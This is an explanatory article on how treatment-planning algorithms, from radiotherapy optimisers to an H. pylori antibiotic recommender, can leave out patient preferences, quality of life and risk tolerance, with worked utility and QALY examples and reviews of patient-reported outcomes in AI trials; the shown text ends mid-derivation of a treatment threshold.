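# Treatment-planning algorithms that leave out patient preferences and quality of life: cases, safety assurance and regulation

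## How a treatment-planning algorithm ranks the options

A treatment-planning algorithm is software that ranks, recommends or designs treatment for an individual patient. Researchers and companies have built such software to shape radiotherapy beams, suggest drug doses in intensive care and choose between antibiotics. Patients and doctors now also ask general-purpose language models about treatment. Much of this software is designed to improve measures that hospitals already record, such as survival, tumour control or a laboratory value. Patients may also care about pain, continence, weeks spent in hospital and how risky the treatment is. Whether any of these affects the recommendation depends on a few design choices, which developers usually make long before the patient arrives.

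### The four parts

Most treatment-planning algorithms have four parts: a list or range of options, a model that predicts each option's outcomes for the patient, an objective that turns the predicted outcomes into one score, and a rule that picks the option with the best score. In reinforcement learning, where software learns from the results of actions, people call the objective the reward. In radiotherapy they call it the cost function, and the lowest score is best.

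*The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician* (Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system simple enough to show all four. It chooses drugs against *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers and is the leading cause of gastric cancer. The options are 23 drug regimens that each appeared at least 500 times in a European registry of prescriptions. The prediction model is a neural network that takes 77 yes-or-no facts about the patient, such as age band, region and other medicines, and returns a number for each regimen. To train it, the team gave every past case a reward of +1 if the drugs had eradicated the bacterium and −1 if not. For a new patient, the system recommends the regimen with the highest number.

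In the registry data, eradication succeeded in 94.1% of cases where the doctor's prescription happened to match the system's recommendation, compared with 88.1% of the rest. This is a comparison of past cases, not a trial, and the team states that nobody should yet use the system to treat patients.

The reward does not include nausea, the number of pills or the length of the course. Ten-day and fourteen-day courses received almost the same average score (0.89 and 0.88), so a patient's strong preference for stopping after ten days could easily decide between them, but the system cannot take it into account. The team also trained only on patients who had completed their regimen, which excluded anyone who stopped because the drugs made them ill. This may not matter much for a short course of antibiotics, since most patients presumably want the infection gone, but the same design would be harder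 to defend for cancer treatment.

The *H. pylori* system ranks a fixed list of drugs, and other software does the same for operations. Optimisers, which are common in radiotherapy, design a plan instead of choosing from a list, adjusting many beam settings until the score stops improving. A learned policy recommends an action for each state a patient may be in, for example a new dose every few hours, and developers train it on hospital records of what doctors did and how the patients fared. Language models fit the four-part scheme least well, because they produce advice as text and nobody has written down an objective for ranking the treatments. Any weighting comes from the training text and from the ratings that developers used to tune the model.

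An algorithm of this kind can include the patient's preferences. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* describes a computer program for women who had had a caesarean and were deciding how to give birth next time. The program held the probabilities of the outcomes for mother and baby. Each woman rated the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 (decision analysts call such a rating a utility), and the program combined her ratings with the probabilities to find the option with the highest expected value. The program has the same four parts as the antibiotic system, but the utilities in its objective come from the woman.

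### An invented example

Suppose that a patient with a pelvic cancer can have one of two treatments. All the figures here are invented. Plan A gives an 80% chance of survival and a 40% chance of lasting incontinence. Plan B gives 76% and 8%. An algorithm scores each plan as

score = survival − *w* × incontinence

where *w* is the weight on incontinence. Plan A then scores 0.80 − 0.40*w* and plan B scores 0.76 − 0.08*w*. Moving from A to B costs 4 percentage points of survival and removes 32 points of incontinence, so the plans tie where *w* = 4/32 = 0.125.

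| Weight *w* | Plan A | Plan B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.760 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.780 | 0.756 | A |
| 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.750 | tie |
| 0.30 | 0.680 | 0.736 | B |

Plan B is better for a patient whose weight *w* is above 0.125, because that patient would give up one point of survival to avoid eight points of incontinence. An algorithm that maximises survival alone has *w* = 0 and picks A for everybody.

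The formula is crude. It lumps mild and severe incontinence together, and it treats a rise in survival from 76% to 77% as equal to a rise from 99% to 100%, which many people would not accept. But it is enough to show where an algorithm can leave out the patient's preferences.

### Three ways in which the patient drops out

The simplest way for an outcome to be left out of the score is for nobody to measure it. If a hospital's records contain deaths but not continence, no model can learn to predict continence from them, and the score will have no second term. This happens easily with anything that only the patient can feel. A patient-reported outcome is a report on symptoms, function or well-being that comes directly from the patient, without a clinician's interpretation. According to the *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* of the FDA, the US drug regulator, symptoms such as nausea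 or the severity of pain can only be measured this way. Software trained on laboratory results and doctors' notes will mostly lack these reports.

An outcome can also be in the data but carry no weight. The model may predict incontinence rates of 40% and 8%, and even display them, while the objective still has *w* = 0. The recommendation is then the same as if nobody had asked about continence, although the remedy is much easier because the data already exist. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an outcome is missing from the data or has no weight. *Clinician perspectives on clinical decision support systems in lung cancer* (Ankolekar, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found 39 decision-support tools for lung cancer, which estimated overall survival or survival without progression of the disease. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment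 Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and Wilson, 2023) notes that methods for planning a sequence of treatments typically assume a single outcome, which leaves no place for a weight on any other.

The omission that is hardest to notice is using the same weight for every patient. To avoid the problem with *w* = 0, a developer might ask some experts, or survey some patients, and set *w* to the average answer. If six of ten patients have *w* = 0.05 and four have *w* = 0.30, the average is 0.15. This is above the tie point, so the algorithm recommends plan B to all ten, and six of them get the plan that suits them less. Plan B has the higher mean score across the ten (0.748 against 0.740) because four of them mind incontinence a lot. Giving each patient the plan that suits them best would raise the mean to 0.762.

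Statisticians usually call a treatment rule optimal if it maximises the mean of one numerical outcome in a population, as Luckett (2017) explains in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*. Experts can combine several outcomes into that one number, but their composite may not reflect how patients differ. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012) reports simulations in which a rule built on a composite did well when the composite closely matched the patient's preferences, but could do poorly when it did not.

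It is easy to miss this because so much of the software is "personalised". The *H. pylori* system is personalised in the sense that its predictions vary with the patient's age, region and medicines. Its objective does not vary with anything. For contrast, *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) uses the objective

*U* = Φ(*H*) × *F* + (1 − Φ(*H*)) × *S*

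Here *F* is the efficacy outcome, *S* is the toxicity outcome (presumably coded so that higher is better, since the formula adds it), and *H* is the patient's preference, which the method estimates from a questionnaire at each stage of treatment. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts *H* into a weight for efficacy between 0 and 1. The two outcomes get equal weight when *H* = 0, and efficacy gets about 84% of the weight when *H* = 1. Two medically identical patients can therefore receive different recommendations if they answer the questionnaire differently.

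Somebody has to choose the weights, and leaving incontinence out of the formula is the same as choosing to set *w* to zero. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses the term "machine paternalism" for software that rests on a narrow, disputed or unstated set of values.

### Why accuracy and fairness do not fix it

The percentages in the invented example are assumed to be correct, so more data or a better neural network would not improve them. The survival-only algorithm still recommends the worse plan to every patient with a weight above 0.125. Inaccurate prediction is a separate fault with separate remedies. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) relays reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology often gave unsafe cancer advice because its developers had trained it on hypothetical patients. Training on real cases would be the obvious remedy for that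 fault, but it would not add a patient's weight to an algorithm that leaves it out.

Demographic bias is a closer relative. Zhang and Zhang also describe an algorithm that used the cost of people's health care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had gone on the care of Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. There too the developers had picked a quantity that was easy to record. But the thing they failed to capture was illness, a matter of fact that does not depend on anyone's wishes. An auditor could test the survival-only algorithm for equal accuracy across race, sex and age, find nothing wrong, and every patient would still get plan A. (If a strong dislike of incontinence were more common in one group than another, a uniform weight would hurt that group more often, and the two faults would overlap.)

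### When preferences change the answer

Leaving out a preference changes the recommendation only where the preference could have changed the ranking. A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically reasonable options in which the best one depends on what the patient values. The U.S. Code defines the term similarly but applies it to care for which "the clinical evidence does not clearly support one treatment option". That wording is slightly misleading because it suggests that more evidence would settle the choice, whereas in the invented example the evidence is perfect and the choice still depends on *w*.

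Surgery for a benign enlarged prostate is a real decision with the same structure. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* describes how rates of the operation varied widely between American regions in the early 1980s because local urologists held different theories of its benefits and harms. Studies later in the decade found that the surgery made urination easier and less frequent, but caused much more incontinence and sexual dysfunction than doctors had appreciated. On average, patients wanted fewer operations than surgeons were performing, though their values varied widely. Most decisions had rested on the urologist's idea of what the outcomes were worth.

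Other decisions have one clearly superior option. *A review of decision support, risk communication and patient information tools* gives the repair of fractures and serious cuts as examples, and says the patient's values would add little or nothing to the choice. In the invented example, a plan C with 80% survival and 8% incontinence would beat plan A on incontinence and plan B on survival. It would have the highest score at every positive weight, so an algorithm with the wrong weight would still rank it first.

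The patient may still refuse the top-ranked treatment. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* suggests that all decisions are preference-sensitive, because a patient can always choose to do nothing, though it adds that some are much more so than others. The *H. pylori* system cannot rank "no treatment" first, because all 23 options on its list are drug regimens.

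It is hard to say how many decisions have one superior option, because which option is superior depends on the objective. Ankolekar and colleagues interviewed nine Dutch lung cancer specialists, most of whom said that patients rarely have several options because one treatment usually offers the best chance of success. The same team reviewed the records of 257 patients at one radiotherapy clinic and found 28 who had departed from the treatment recommended by the tumour board, a meeting of specialists. Fourteen did so out of preference, and twelve of those fourteen chose something less intensive.

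Fourteen in 257 is about one in twenty, which might mean that the specialists are mostly right or that few patients hear that there is a choice. The interviews lend some support to the second explanation, since the team reports that preferences are seldom made explicit. The count also leaves out anyone who turned down radiotherapy altogether, because all 257 patients had it.

### Whose preference

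In shared decision-making, clinician and patient compare the options and choose based on the patient's informed preferences. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, asks clinicians to make sure that the patient understands the risks, benefits and possible consequences of each option, always including no treatment or no change. It also tells clinicians to accept that patients may weigh these differently from their doctors. Clinician and patient can decide without giving *w* a value, but an algorithm needs a value for *w* or something equivalent, and a developer might be tempted to get it from a source that is easier to use than asking the patient.

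A questionnaire on patient-reported outcomes can show that a man leaks urine every day and that this bothers him, but not how much survival he would have traded to avoid the leakage.

Doctors' beliefs are also a poor substitute for patients' own preferences. A Dartmouth College news item, *‘Silent’ Misdiagnoses by Doctors Are Common, and Come at Great Cost* (2012), cites a *BMJ* article reporting that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but the figure from patients was 7%. That comparison concerns patients in general. In *Mind the gap* (2018), Tentori, Pighin and colleagues tested whether doctors know the preferences of the particular patients they advise.

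In one study, 20 men with newly diagnosed, localised prostate cancer rated the importance of eight features of treatment, including cure, discomfort, duration and permanent erectile dysfunction. Ten urologists, who had already met these men and recommended a treatment, estimated their ratings, as did ten architects who knew only each man's age and diagnosis. The average rank correlation with the patients' own ratings (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.33 for the urologists and 0.29 for the architects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These urologists' estimates were far too inaccurate to replace the patients' answers. The study was too small to show that urologists are no better than architects at this task, and the statistical evidence that the two groups were equally accurate was weak.

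Asking patients what matters to them is also difficult, because their answers can depend on the form of the question. In the same study, when the men rated each feature separately, curing the cancer received on average 21% of the total weight. When the same men divided 100 points among groups of features, and then within each group, it received 40%.

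## Quality of life: how it is measured and why algorithms miss it

To account for quality of life, an algorithm needs a prediction of how the patient will feel and function after each treatment, and a number for how good or bad that would be. Questionnaires can supply the data for the prediction, but the number has to come from asking people what they would give up.

### What the questionnaires record

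A patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) is a tested questionnaire in which patients report on their own health. One of the shortest is the EQ-5D, which has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its newer version, patients choose one of five levels for each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. None of the questions is about a specific disease, so researchers can use the EQ-5D to compare a hip replacement with a treatment for depression. But someone who has lost their voice has nowhere to report it, except perhaps under "usual activities".

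The QLQ-C30, from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), has 30 questions for people with any kind of cancer. They include "Have you lacked appetite?" and "Have you vomited?" Patients answer these two for the past week with "not at all", "a little", "quite a bit" or "very much". Extra modules cover particular cancers.

Doctors in cancer trials usually grade side effects with a list from the US National Cancer Institute, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). Oncology Nursing News' *Physicians less likely to report cancer treatment toxicities than their patients* describes the PRO-CTCAE as the institute's patient-reported version of that list. The PRO-CTCAE has questions on how often a symptom occurs, how bad it is and how much it interferes with daily life.

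### Turning a health state into a number

A utility normally runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Researchers have two standard ways of measuring it, and both rely on a hypothetical choice.

In the standard gamble, an interviewer describes a health state, say life without natural speech, and offers a risky way out of it. The person can stay in that state for certain, or take a treatment that gives full health with probability *p* and immediate death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until the person cannot decide. The expected utility of the treatment is

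*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

so at the point of indecision the utility of the health state is also *p*. Somebody who would run a 10% risk of death to get their voice back, but no more, gives life without it a utility of 0.90. The method mixes two things, because a person who hates gambling will give a higher number than a bolder person who minds the loss of speech just as much.

The time trade-off involves no gamble. The person chooses between *t* years in the health state and a shorter time, *x* years, in full health, and the utility is *x*/*t* at the value of *x* where the two seem equally good. If ten years without speech seem as good as eight in full health, the utility is 0.8. Hamilton, Bins and colleagues (2016), in *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer*, used this method with 114 participants, who valued written descriptions of life after chemoradiotherapy and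 life after removal of the larynx. The calculation treats every year as equally valuable. That will be wrong for, say, a man who wants above all to see his daughter graduate in two years, and who would give up later years but not those two.

Some people judge a health state to be worse than death. Researchers measure this with adapted versions of both questions, and the utility is below 0.

Analysts calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying years of life by the utility of the person's health state, so ten years at a utility of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. If the person's health changes, they calculate the QALYs for each period and add them. *Historical and methodological perspectives cancer outcomes research* presents the QALY as a way to combine quality and quantity of life into one value for economic analyses, and using it to advise a single patient goes beyond that purpose.

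### Voice against years

Suppose, with invented figures, a patient has cancer of the larynx, and surgery gives 6 expected years without natural speech while radiotherapy gives 4.5 years with normal speech. If life without natural speech has utility *u* and life with it has utility 1, surgery is worth 6*u* QALYs and radiotherapy 4.5, so they are equal when *u* = 4.5/6 = 0.75. A patient with *u* = 0.9 does better with surgery (5.4 QALYs), while a patient with *u* = 0.6 does better with radiotherapy, since surgery would give only 3.6.

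An algorithm that maximises life expectancy in effect sets *u* to 1 and recommends surgery to everyone. Pauker and McNeil (1981), in *Impact patient preferences selection therapy*, had already pointed out that five-year survival and life expectancy both ignore patients' preferences, and proposed utility theory as the remedy. In this example, a doctor could do without a value for *u* by asking whether the patient would give up a year and a half out of six to keep their voice, since the tie point is itself a time trade-off question.

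McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, studied the trade-off between survival and speech in treating cancer of the larynx. For a tumour that had immobilised the vocal cords but not spread beyond them, removing the larynx gave about 60% survival at three years, while radiation gave 30–40% but preserved normal or nearly normal speech. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives) and used expected utility theory to work out which treatment suited each person's answers. About 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

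Twenty per cent of 37 is only seven or eight people. In a letter to the journal, *Speech and Survival*, Wise and colleagues also objected that none of the volunteers had laryngeal cancer, so their answers might not carry over to people who did. The objection is fair, but a later time trade-off study, *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, did ask patients and found that a similar share, 20%, would accept a shorter life to preserve their voice or their quality of life before the operation. Of the health professionals in that study, 46% thought that their patients would. A developer who took the weight on speech from clinicians might therefore overvalue speech and deprive some patients of years that they wanted.

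The medical facts have since changed. *Concurrent Chemo and Radiotherapy* (Forastiere, 2003) describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs trial that compared surgery plus radiotherapy with chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy. Two-year survival was 68% in both groups, and 64% of patients in the non-surgical group kept their larynx. If survival is equal, a patient no longer has to give up years of life for a chance of keeping their voice. This is a good reason for software to store utilities separately from survival figures, because a patient's *u* can still be valid after new survival figures make the old recommendation outdated.

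### Treatments that some patients would refuse

The differences can be larger near the end of life. Fried and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, questioned 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They considered treatments that differed in burden (length of hospital stay, amount of testing and how invasive the procedures were) and in outcome. Without treatment, they would die of their disease.

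Nearly all participants (98.7%) would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health. Of that group, 11.2% would refuse treatment if the burden were high, 74.4% if they would survive with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if the impairment were cognitive. When the bad outcomes were possible rather than certain, fewer people accepted treatment that risked impairment than treatment that risked death.

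A survival-maximising algorithm would recommend treatment in every scenario where the outcome was certain, because the alternative was death. Taken literally, the refusals mean that most of these people gave severe impairment a utility below 0. But about a quarter would still accept treatment that left them severely disabled, and about one in nine would accept it if it left them cognitively impaired, so assigning everyone a negative utility would also be wrong. Preferences did not differ by main diagnosis, so software could not have inferred them from the disease recorded in the notes.

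These answers were about imagined states, and they may depend on the form of the question as much as the prostate patients' ratings did. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982), surgery looked substantially more attractive than radiation when the researchers described the results as chances of living instead of chances of dying. If an algorithm stores one answer to one question, that answer may therefore reflect how the question was worded.

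### Why the records lack these outcomes

Most training data come from what clinicians write down, and clinicians write down fewer symptoms than patients have. Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment*, compared doctors' and patients' reports of symptoms for 1,090 patients in three randomised trials of treatment for breast and lung cancer. After each of the first three cycles, patients completed the QLQ-C30 and an extra module, and doctors graded side effects on a form that already listed all six symptoms below.

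| Symptom | Patients who reported it | Patients for whom doctors recorded it | Share of patients' reports that doctors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | 62.3% | 18.5% | 74.4% |
| Constipation | 51.0% | 18.6% | 69.3% |
| Hair loss | 50.8% | 19.1% | 65.2% |
| Diarrhoea | 35.7% | 22.8% | 50.8% |
| Vomiting | 26.0% | 23.5% | 47.3% |
| Nausea | 60.0% | 44.8% | 40.7% |

Even among patients who answered "very much", doctors missed half of the cases of appetite loss and 13% of the cases of vomiting. The doctors' and patients' totals for vomiting look close only because doctors also recorded vomiting in 107 patients who had not reported it. One reason is that patients answered for the past week and doctors for the whole cycle of three or four weeks. That difference should have made the patients' totals lower, but they were higher for every symptom. An algorithm learns from individual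 records, so totals that match on average are not much help.

The data are from trials that recruited between 2003 and 2011, but later work has similar findings. *Clinician-reported symptomatic adverse events in cancer trials* covers 207 randomised trials published between 2004 and 2017. In 133 of them (64.2%), patients' reports and clinicians' records of side effects differed on whether a treatment arm did better. In 104 trials, the experimental treatment did better in the patients' reports but not in the clinicians' records. Some of this disagreement is probably not error, since a drug that shrinks a painful tumour can improve a patient's life while causing more side effects.

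*Clinical Trial Toxicity Reporting by Investigators May Not Reflect Patients’ Viewpoint* (European Society for Medical Oncology, 2017) also reported little agreement between doctors' grades and patients' answers in a large trial. Karin Jordan, who discussed the results, asked which of the two was right. Patients are surely better judges of whether they feel sick, but doctors may well know better whether the drug is the cause. Di Maio and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the missing reports of appetite loss, which advanced cancer often causes by itself.

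Hospital records also tend to stop when the patient leaves. Hospitals record a death on the ward the same day, but they mostly don't record whether patients can swallow, work or sleep through the night in the months after discharge, unless those patients return to the same hospital.

Questionnaires would fill some of these gaps if everyone answered them. The three cancer trials enrolled 1,459 patients, but Di Maio and colleagues could use only the 1,090 who had both a questionnaire and a doctor's toxicity record for at least one of the three cycles. The included patients were more often Canadian and more often in the fittest category than those left out. Doctors had also recorded more side effects in them, perhaps because they received slightly more treatment. It is unclear which way missing data bias the results, so a developer cannot safely assume that patients who don't answer resemble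 the rest. *Using artificial intelligence to predict patient outcomes from patient-reported outcome measures*, a 2025 review of 94 studies, found that researchers handle missing answers inconsistently.

Even when a trial collects patients' answers, it may not publish them. *Health-related quality of life in esophageal cancer* cites an analysis of 488 randomised trials, of which 30% had no patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) in the protocol. Of the published trials that had planned to use PROMs, 44% reported all of them and 21% reported none.

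### How often trials of medical AI ask the patient

*The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence* (Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2023) covers 627 trials of AI health technologies found on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov up to September 2022. Of these, 152 (24%) used a PROM or a looser measure, such as a visual scale or a questionnaire about the patient's experience or the software's usability. (The article's discussion gives 7% for PROMs as a trial endpoint and does not explain the difference.) An earlier review had found PROMs in 27% of all trials registered between 2007 and 2013.

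The share was much higher for treatment tools (49%) than for diagnostic ones (6%), which makes sense because a better reading of a scan may not change how a patient feels for some time. But the 49% is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the 152 trials tested smartphone apps for patients, often for mental health, and only 11 tested decision-support software for treatment. The share was 8% for tools intended for clinicians.

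A PROM at the end of a trial shows whether patients felt better, but it does not put quality of life into the algorithm's objective. For that, the model has to predict how the patient will feel under each option. Only two of the 627 trials tested software that predicted a patient-reported outcome, and another 24 (4%) tested software that used patient-reported outcomes as an input. Some cases may be missing because the register's entries were often vague, and half of them described the technology only as artificial intelligence.

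Newer counts use different selection rules, so they cannot show whether the share has risen. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34.5% of 84 published trials of AI-based digital health tools assessed quality of life. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Clinical Trials* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25.5% of 51 trials on stroke, brain injury and spinal cord injury used PROMs.

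*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) found no patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) in 11 randomised trials, though most of those trials were about diagnosis, screening or prevention. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, a 2026 review, found that 2 of 15 studies measured quality of life directly. That result is harder to excuse, because quality of life is the main purpose of palliative care.

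### Getting patients' reports into the software

Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (*Embedding patient-reported outcomes at the heart of artificial intelligence health-care technologies*, 2023) argue that developers should decide at the design stage whether patients' reports will be an input to the model, the outcome it predicts, or the measure used to evaluate it in a trial. They object in particular to training and testing software against clinicians' judgement instead of what happened to patients, because the resulting model can miss whatever clinicians overlook.

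People in underserved groups report more knee pain than radiologists would expect from their X-rays. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays, and it predicted pain in these groups much more accurately than the radiologist did. The model used the same kind of images that radiologists already used, and the gain came from changing what it was trained to predict.

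Most of the practical remedies concern data. Cruz Rivera and colleagues want hospitals to collect patients' reports as part of standard care for all kinds of conditions, because few existing datasets are large enough to train a model. They ask developers to choose questionnaires with patients, to prefer ones validated in the population concerned, and to check that the training data include people of different ages, ethnic groups and incomes. They also recommend two reporting guidelines for trial protocols, SPIRIT-AI and SPIRIT-PRO. Clinicians may resist because they lack time or confidence, though there is evidence that they will collect the reports once trained.

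These proposals are sensible but largely untested. According to the article, there is little evidence on the costs and benefits of including patients' reports in AI systems. Its strongest cited result is from a cancer trial in which patients reported symptoms online and clinicians received automatic email alerts. Survival and quality of life improved, and hospital admissions fell. The system used no AI, so the trial supports listening to patients during treatment but is only indirect evidence for using their reports in treatment-planning algorithms.

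### Adding a quality-of-life term

Suppose the data problem were solved and a model could predict each patient's EQ-5D answers under every treatment. The simplest next step would be to maximise QALYs, using utilities from a published value set, which is a table with one utility for each EQ-5D state. Researchers usually build a value set by asking a sample of the public to value some of the states, often by time trade-off, and fitting a formula to the answers.

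This would at least stop the algorithm from treating all survivors alike. But the utilities in the table are averages, with the same drawback as the averaged weight on incontinence. Suppose ten patients face the invented choice between surgery and radiotherapy, eight with *u* = 0.85 and two with *u* = 0.10. Their average of 0.70 is below the tie point, so all ten get radiotherapy, although eight would do better with surgery (5.1 QALYs against 4.5). An algorithm that ignored quality of life would have given all ten surgery, which is the right treatment for those eight but much worse than radiotherapy for the other two.

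The average may also come from people who don't have the condition. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than the public rates the same condition. The public tends to picture the loss, while people with the disability have had years to find other ways of doing things and other things to enjoy. Some researchers reply that high ratings can also reflect lowered expectations, and that a person can be content and still want a cure.

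The gap between a value set's rating of life with a disability and the patient's own rating can affect treatment for an unrelated condition. Suppose a cancer drug adds 1.5 years of life, but its side effects are equivalent to losing one healthy year. For a patient otherwise in full health, the balance is 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. If the value set gives a wheelchair user's ordinary life a utility of 0.6, the balance is (1.5 × 0.6) − 1 = −0.1, and the algorithm advises against the drug. The patient might rate that life at 0.9, which would make the balance (1.5 × 0.9) − 1 = +0.35.

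Using the patient's own utility avoids this problem. But a patient deciding whether to have their larynx removed has never lived without it, so their *u* is a forecast and could be as mistaken as the public's. Talking to people who have had the operation might help.

There is a much better case for averages when a health service decides what to fund. It has to choose before it knows who the patients will be, and money spent on one disease is not available for another, so it needs a common scale. A sample of the public represents the people who pay for the service and may one day need any part of it. If the service used patients' own ratings instead, and people with paralysis rated their lives close to 1, preventing paralysis would add almost no QALYs. Critics object that using the public's ratings makes a year of a disabled person's life count for less than a year of anyone else's.

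If a hospital could afford only one of the two laryngeal treatments, choosing by the average would be defensible. Radiotherapy would give the ten patients 45 QALYs in total, and surgery would give them 42. If the hospital provides both, choosing each patient's treatment according to their own utilities gives a total of 49.8 QALYs.

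## Risk tolerance and decision thresholds

Risk tolerance is how willing a person is to accept a chance of a bad outcome for a chance of a better one. Because treatment outcomes are uncertain, two patients who agree on how good each outcome would be can still prefer different treatments. An algorithm can leave out risk tolerance even if it has the right utility for every health state.

### Valuing years and gambling for them

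Suppose one treatment gives an even chance of ten more years in good health or immediate death, and another gives four years for certain. The first gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 years on average, so an algorithm that maximises expected years recommends it. But suppose *t* more years have a utility of √*t* for this patient. The first treatment then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58, the same as 2.5 certain years (√2.5 ≈ 1.58). Decision analysts call these 2.5 years the treatment's certainty equivalent. The second treatment gives more than 2.5 years, so the patient should choose it.

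In *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients*, Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues (1994) put the same gamble to 30 men who had been free of testicular cancer for at least two years. They asked how many certain years would be as good as the gamble, and 26 of the men could answer. The median answer was four years, so a typical man in this group would value the two treatments equally. The answers ranged from one year to seven. The researchers also asked about two related gambles and fitted a curve of the form *t*ʳ to each man's answers, where *r* = 1 means that he maximises expected years and *r* = 0.5 is the square root. The mean *r* was 0.74, and 85% of the men had values below 1.

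A man may give a low answer because he cares most about the next few years, so that years six to ten add little, or because he values every year equally but hates to gamble with his life. Gafni and Torrance (1984), in *Risk Attitude and Time Preference in Health*, split risk attitude further, into quantity, time preference and gambling effects that add up to the whole.

Stiggelbout and colleagues thought that their patients' attitudes to gambling mattered more than their attitudes to time. The men would give up years of life to avoid chemotherapy, but they would not accept a proportionate risk of immediate death. Chemotherapy lowered the value of a two-year period by 0.20 when the men traded time, but by only 0.10 in the standard gamble, where they had to risk death. One man who had been willing to trade years said of the risk of dying, "even if it is only one percent, I won't take the risk".

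Software given only a patient's choices about gambles can therefore give the wrong advice about a choice that involves no gamble. Suppose one patient has the square-root utility, and another values every year equally but treats a chance *p* of survival as if it were *p*². Both value an even chance of ten years at 2.5 certain years (0.5² × 10 for the second patient), and they would agree about any other chance of ten years against immediate death. But if both had to choose between ten certain years in a health state with a quality of 0.8 and seven certain years in full health, the first would do better with seven years (√7 = 2.65, against 0.8 × √10 = 2.53) and the second with ten (0.8 × 10 = 8, against 7).

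The second patient breaks the rules of expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, doubts that rational people must maximise expected utility, and applies this to volunteers for early studies of HIV cures, some of which seem to offer participants more medical risk than benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory. A developer who uses expected utility takes a side in this dispute, probably unintentionally.

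### Surgery or radiotherapy for lung cancer

An operation for lung cancer may add years to a patient's life but may also kill the patient within days. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, found them quite averse to risking immediate death, and combined these attitudes with survival data for surgery and radiotherapy. Radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice for several of the patients, even though surgery could offer better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy.

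For example, suppose 10% of patients die in surgery and the rest live six years, while radiotherapy gives everyone five. Average survival is longer with surgery (5.4 years), but a patient with the square-root utility values surgery the same as a certain 4.86 years (0.9² × 6) and should therefore have radiotherapy.

Choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early-stage lung cancer still involves a trade-off between short-term and long-term survival. *Comparison of surgical and radiotherapy outcomes in octogenarians*, an analysis of American registry data for 2011–2020, found that surgical patients survived less well than radiotherapy patients during the first seven months and much better afterwards. Median survival was 67 months after surgery and 33 after radiotherapy. Surgeons presumably operated on the fitter patients, so the operation itself probably explains only part of that gap.

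The 1978 study's method may have exaggerated the patients' caution. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, pointed out that the questions used a 50% chance of dying immediately, and that a patient with a moral rule against suicide might refuse any such lottery. A 50% chance of dying within a week might have produced less cautious answers. They also imagined a patient who values a quick, clean death, such as one during an operation, but cannot express this in a lottery over years of life.

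Some patients take risks where an algorithm would predict caution. In the broadcast *Gambling on cancer treatments*, Warner (2012) described a study in which over a hundred cancer patients chose between a certain extra year or two and a 10% chance of at least four more years. A clear majority preferred the gamble. For the gamble to match a certain 18 months on average, the 10% who benefited would have to gain 15 years each. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a review of research on lung cancer drugs, also discusses patients' willingness to take a risk for a small chance of lasting survival, which some researchers call the value of hope.

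These results may not conflict, because risk tolerance depends on the alternatives. According to *Risk acceptance and risk aversion* (2004), a review of patients' attitudes to lung surgery, patients who are certain that their cancer will progress and that nothing else can cure it will accept extremely high risks of dying in the operation. Aversion to surgery can lead patients to decline it if they have another possible cure, such as radiotherapy, or doubt the diagnosis. Software should therefore not measure a patient's risk tolerance once and reuse the score for every later decision.

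### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to decide on treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. Let *p* be the probability of disease. Treatment improves the outcome of a sick patient by *B* (the benefit) and worsens the outcome of a well one by *H* (the harm), both measured in utility. Treating is better than not treating on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

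Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, so the rule is to treat when

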